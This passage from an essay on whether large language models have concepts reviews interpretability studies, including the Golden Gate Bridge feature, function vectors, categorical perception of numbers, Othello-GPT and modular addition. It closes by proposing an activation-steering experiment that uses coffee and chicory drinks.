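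A successful intervention can also mislead. The coffees average (4, 2) and the other drinks (0, −2), a difference of (4, 4). Subtracting this difference from filter coffee's activations changes the network's answer, but only the change in x₂ has any effect. An experimenter who took (4, 4) to represent the plant would wrongly conclude that the network classifies drinks by origin. Testing a lookalike such as chicory brew would expose the mistake, because the network will classify it as coffee if its activations are (0, 2).

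### One feature for many descriptions

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a model has a basic form of conceptual understanding when a single feature links the different manifestations of a thing. They use "feature" to mean roughly a direction along which the model has learned to tell inputs apart.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It was active for the bridge's name, for descriptions such as "the coloured bridge in SF", for text in several languages and for photographs. It reached its highest values only when the input concerned that bridge, so it was not a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in every conversation. For example, it answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself"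 when asked about the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

The researchers found this feature with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. The set is large because a model seems to store many more features than a layer has activations, by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the autoencoder produced millions of features, including one for transport infrastructure that responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that researchers disagree about how many of these features the model itself uses.

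This is good evidence that one representation can cover many variants, since a photograph and a French sentence have no surface properties in common. It is much weaker evidence that the feature distinguishes the bridge from lookalikes. An experimenter could test this with Lisbon's red suspension bridge, which looks a lot like the Golden Gate, or with a description of an exact replica built elsewhere. If the feature were just as active for the replica, it would be following the bridge's appearance. Amplifying the feature shows only that it can make the model talk about the bridge. To test whether the model needs the feature to recognise the bridge, an experimenter could turn it off and ask for the name of the orange bridge in San Francisco.

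The representation that covers a concept's variants may not be the one the model uses to perform a task. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) defines abstraction much as Otsuka defines invariance. A model's representation of *antonym*, for example, should stay the same when the input's language or format changes but its meaning doesn't. Earlier researchers had identified "function vectors", which drive a model's performance when it must infer a task from a few examples, such as pairs of opposites. According to *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), function vectors for the same concept are nearly perpendicular, meaning they have almost nothing in common, when one comes from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions.

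The researchers also found "concept vectors" that are more stable across formats, by selecting the parts of the network that represent a concept consistently. But these differ from the vectors that drive performance. In the earlier study, stable vectors existed for *antonym* and *category* but not for *previous* and *next*.

The stable vector is a good candidate for the model's concept of an antonym on the invariance account, but the function vectors are better candidates on the procedure account. If the procedure account is right, the model may have one concept of an antonym for open questions and another for multiple choice.

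### Structure that similarity can explain

Much of the other evidence concerns which things a model represents as close together. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with human judgements from 1970s psychology experiments, which covered 1,049 items in 34 categories such as birds and furniture. An algorithm called k-means sorted the items into clusters of nearby vectors. The clusters' agreement with the human categories averaged about 0.55 at each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. BERT-large, an early model with only 340 million parameters (adjustable numbers), scored 0.60, matching or exceeding models a hundred times its size.

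The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector was to the vector for its category, such as *robin* to *bird*. For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. Some of this gap may come from the measure, because writers use "bird" and "robin" in different sentences, however typical robins are.

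Even a closer match to the old typicality ratings would not show that a model tracks the concept. Those ratings include the bat as an atypical bird, so it falls near the bottom of the scale with the penguin, although the penguin is a variant of bird and the bat only looks like one.

Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress information more efficiently than people do. They score a set of categories by adding the information needed to specify the categories to the spread within them:

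L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from the centre of the category)

For eight items in two groups of four, I(X; C) is log₂ 8 − log₂ 4, or 1 bit. A lower L is better, and the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories. But k-means chooses clusters to make this kind of spread small, so its clusters had an advantage over categories that people formed for other purposes.

A word's vector also depends on the sentence around it. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) studied this in 23 models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt and into five others, which asked the model to think of the word's category, sensory properties, typical situation or emotional associations, or of general knowledge about it. They subtracted the neutral vector from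 each of the others to see how far and in which direction the context had moved the word's vector.

The best single direction explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in how words moved, whereas it would have explained most of it if every word had moved the same way. Still, words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, and concrete words varied less in direction than abstract ones, although the correlations were modest, at roughly −0.2 to −0.4.

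Hu and colleagues compared models by the positions of words relative to one another, ignoring rotation and overall size, as one does when comparing the shapes of triangles. For most pairs of models the similarity was above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a drop near the last layers. The team could also use how words move in one model to predict how they move in another. Suppose that in the first model *coffee* moves mostly like *tea* (weight 0.8) and slightly like *hammer* (weight 0.2). If *tea* moves by (2, 0) in the second model and *hammer* by (0, 5), the prediction for *coffee* is 0.8 × (2, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 5) = (1.6, 1). Predictions that used hundreds of words instead of two were clearly better than chance, but their accuracy fell to about chance level when the weights were shuffled.

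Hu and colleagues suggest that this explains how concepts can be both stable and flexible, because their positions shift with context but the relations between them stay consistent. Their alignment scores mostly compare different models in the same context, so they are better evidence that models match each other than that one model stays consistent across contexts. Two models can relate *coffee* to every other word in the same way without having any vector in common, which is close to the view that a concept's role in inference makes it the concept it is. But as with the Twin Earth models, even a perfect match would not settle whether their words refer to the same things. Like the match between Evo 2's activity and the evolutionary tree, this is a finding about distances, and the team did not intervene to test whether those distances affect what a model does.

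Even a sharp boundary between categories can come from surface form. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether models represent 9 and 10 as further apart than their values would suggest. The six models came from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families and had 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. Cacioli put the numbers 4 to 20 into ordinary sentences, measured the distance between the activations for each pair and compared two formulas:

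d(x, y) = |log x − log y|

d(x, y) = |log x − log y| + 1 if x and y have different numbers of digits

Both formulas give 0.12 for 8 and 9. For 9 and 10, the first gives 0.11 and the second gives 1.11. The second formula fitted better in all six models, at every layer chosen for the main analysis. It had no advantage when Cacioli put the boundary at 15, and a much larger advantage at the real boundary of 100.

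Only Gemma and Qwen could name the category. When asked whether a number had one digit or two, Gemma switched its answer at exactly 10 and Qwen at 11 or 12. The others never clearly switched, which is roughly the reverse of potemkin understanding. But one of the four was a base model, not trained to answer questions, and Mistral mostly chose options by their position, so their failures may partly reflect trouble with the questionnaire.

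One-digit and two-digit numbers look different on the page, so surface similarity is enough to explain the boundary between them. Cacioli found no such boundary between hot and cold temperatures, and concludes that knowing a pair of category words is not enough to produce one. But the test put the boundary at about 22 °C, which weakens the comparison because that temperature is warm for a room and cold for a cup of coffee.

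Cacioli also pushed the activations of one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. At layer 5, this changed the model's confidence about which of two numbers was larger by 0.62. The effect was 0.02 at layer 16 and 0.06 at layer 23, near where the category structure was clearest. Choosing the layer with the clearest pattern would therefore have meant choosing one where the pattern had little effect on the model's confidence.

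### Causes, board positions and sums

Sorting things by how they came about requires some idea of what different processes do. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for such knowledge in eleven models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. They used sentences describing four kinds of events: probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with "yesterday", which makes no sense).

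For each pair of kinds, the team took sentences that differed only slightly, subtracted the activations at the final full stop and averaged the differences. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along the resulting direction. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this worked at least as well as comparing the probabilities the model assigned to each sentence. It also worked for "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same words. In another difficult pair, either a microscope or a traveller funds scientific research. The microscope fits the topic but makes the sentence nonsensical. The directions reliably distinguished pairs like this, which sentence probabilities systematically got wrong.

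The directions also predicted where people disagree. Lepori and colleagues fitted a statistical model to people's answers, using each sentence's position along three directions, and tested it on sentences left out of the fitting. These are some of their examples for Gemma-2-9B:

| Someone is about to ... | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
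| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

In a preliminary intervention, the team added the directions to the activations of two small models as they completed 30 sentences. For a sentence about fixing a car, Gemma-2-2B normally named a hammer and a screwdriver as the tools. With the impossible direction added, it named a broken mirror, and with the inconceivable direction, a smile. The intervention didn't always work. Even with the inconceivable direction added, Llama-3.2-3B still named a bat as the thing used to hit a ball. On average, the completions became more surprising in the expected order. But the team compared them with completions produced without any intervention,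 not with the effect of adding random directions of the same size, which might also have made the output stranger.

This work bears on process more directly than the studies of grouping, because ice and fire differ in what they do to a drink. But the direction from improbable to probable closely matches people's ratings of how likely an event is, so the models may represent how expected an event is without representing its causes. A model could also represent which processes are possible without using a thing's history to classify it. For example, it may represent the fact that roasting darkens beans and still classify any dark, bitter drink as coffee.

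Interventions on a model trained on a board game provide stronger evidence. Beckmann and Queloz describe Othello-GPT, a small model trained only to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of earlier moves. Researchers trained 64 probes, one for each square, to detect whether the square was empty or held a piece belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The probes were almost always right. When the researchers changed the model's activations as though a square had been emptied, the model chose moves that suited the altered board.

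Othello-GPT has a representation that covers many variants, since different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and this representation affects what the model does. But the probes detect where the pieces are now, not how they got there. This suits Othello, in which the legal moves depend only on the position and whose turn it is. The origin account instead requires a representation that differs for two drinks with identical contents but different histories.

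The best evidence for the procedure account comes from an even simpler task. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer network to add numbers modulo 113, so the count restarts at 0 after 112. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which becomes 13. The network first memorised the sums in its training data and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all new sums right.

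It had learned to treat numbers as angles, with 113 making a full turn. To add two numbers, it combines their angles α and β with formulas such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

Each possible answer c to the sum a + b then gets the score

score(c) = Σₖ cos(360° × k × (a + b − c) / 113)

The sum runs over five values of k. With k = 1 alone, the correct answer to 55 + 71 scores 1 and its neighbour 14 scores 0.998, so the two are hard to tell apart. With a larger k, such as 20, the neighbour scores only 0.44. Some distant wrong answers then score nearly 1, but only the correct answer scores high for every k.

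The researchers switched off this mechanism to see how much the network relied on memory, and switched off everything else to see how well the mechanism worked alone. This shows much more than the ARC models' correct grids did, because the researchers identified the procedure itself and confirmed that it produced the answers. It doesn't show whether a large model's concept of coffee rests on a similarly simple mechanism.

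### Are the traces scattered?

A contributor to the forum LessWrong has argued that looking for concepts in a network's activations is largely hopeless. On this view, a king is a king because of a role that arose from contact between farmers and bandits, presumably because farmers needed protection, and nobody could discover that role by studying the king's molecules. Kings leave traces in a huge number of texts, and each trace affects the network during training, but the effects need not collect in one place. A model could therefore talk sensibly about kings using many independent traces, without a compact representation of what unites them.

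One objection from commenters was that a pattern spread over many neurons can still form a single direction, just as the direction (4, 4) involved both activations in the coffee example. Another commenter accepted that traces might be scattered across a network's weights, the fixed numbers it learns in training, but argued against expecting the same in its activations. If many conclusions depend on whether the role of a king is relevant, it is more efficient for the network to work this out once and reuse the result than to keep several incomplete copies. Another pointed to the abstract features that researchers had already found in Claude 3 Sonnet.

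The contributor replied that those are features of text, not of the world. A network might represent the word "king", and even talk of farmers and bandits, yet represent the events as unconnected fragments. The question is then again whether text connects a model's words to things, as with water, and no discovery about activations could settle that.

The original claim about scattered traces is easier to test. If one representation covers all variants of a concept, changing it should change every conclusion that depends on it, whereas changing one of many independent traces should change only a few. The commenter's point about reuse seems persuasive, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature supports it, but other evidence favours scattered traces.

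Beckmann and Queloz report that large models usually solve a problem through several mechanisms at once. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines a rough estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the final digits. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it combines one pathway that favours sports in general with another that leads from the name to basketball. Beckmann and Queloz don't think this rules out understanding. People look for a few simple principles partly because they can't keep a thousand rules of thumb in mind, and a model has no such limit. If they are right, a model might reliably tell variants of a concept from lookalikes without having one representation that covers all the variants.

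### The same words in a different order

A decisive experiment would need variants and lookalikes described in the same words. The sentences about the teacher and the laptop suggest how to write them:

- This drink comes from roasted coffee beans and tastes like roasted chicory root.
- This drink comes from roasted chicory root and tastes like roasted coffee beans.

The first drink is a variant according to the origin account, and the second is a lookalike. A model that only registered which words were present could not tell them apart. Two more sentences complete the set, one with coffee beans in both places and one with chicory root in both. Let v(source, taste) be the activations at the final full stop. Then:

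source direction = ½ × [v(coffee, coffee) − v(chicory, coffee) + v(coffee, chicory) − v(chicory, chicory)]

Each subtraction compares two drinks that taste the same, so the result should mostly reflect their source. The experimenter can find a taste direction the same way, and should average both directions over many sets with different phrasing and other substitutes, such as barley and acorns.

The next step is to add the source direction to the activations for the lookalike and ask the model about the drink. The possible results include these:

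| What the model does | Is it coffee? | Would a failed coffee harvest raise its price? | Does it taste like coffee? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses one representation of source for both membership and inference | changes to yes | changes to yes | still yes |
| Represents source but classifies by taste | yes all along | changes to yes | still yes |
| Relies on scattered traces | may change | may change, independently of the first answer | still yes |

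A second check would be to add the taste direction to the model's representation of an unrelated drink, such as one made from chicory that tastes of chicory. This should make a model that classifies by taste answer "coffee", but should not change the answer of one that classifies by source.

*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) already uses part of this design. The researchers intervened on Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B during a task that tested whether a property of one category extends to another. In one condition, they trained the intervention only on cases in which kinship and similarity agreed, so it could have relied on either. They also tested whether the part of a model's activity that is sensitive to kinship is also sensitive to similarity. The coffee experiment would replace kinship with source, and would test judgments about what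 a thing is as well as what follows from it.

The experimenter should compare the results with those for random directions of the same size and, given what Cacioli found in Llama, try every layer. The questions should come in several formats and languages, because the vectors that drive answers to open questions may not drive answers to multiple-choice ones. The experimenter should also find the source direction with some drinks and test it on others, such as decaf, instant granules and a latte. A direction that worked only on the drinks used to find it would be closer to a memory of those drinks than to a concept of coffee.

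A failure would be harder to interpret, because if adding the source direction changed nothing, the model might not use source, or it might represent source in a form that no single direction captures. Asking the same questions without the intervention would help distinguish these possibilities. If the model already called the variant coffee and the lookalike a substitute, across many new drinks described in the same words, it would have to be using source somehow, and the experimenter would have to look for it in another form.
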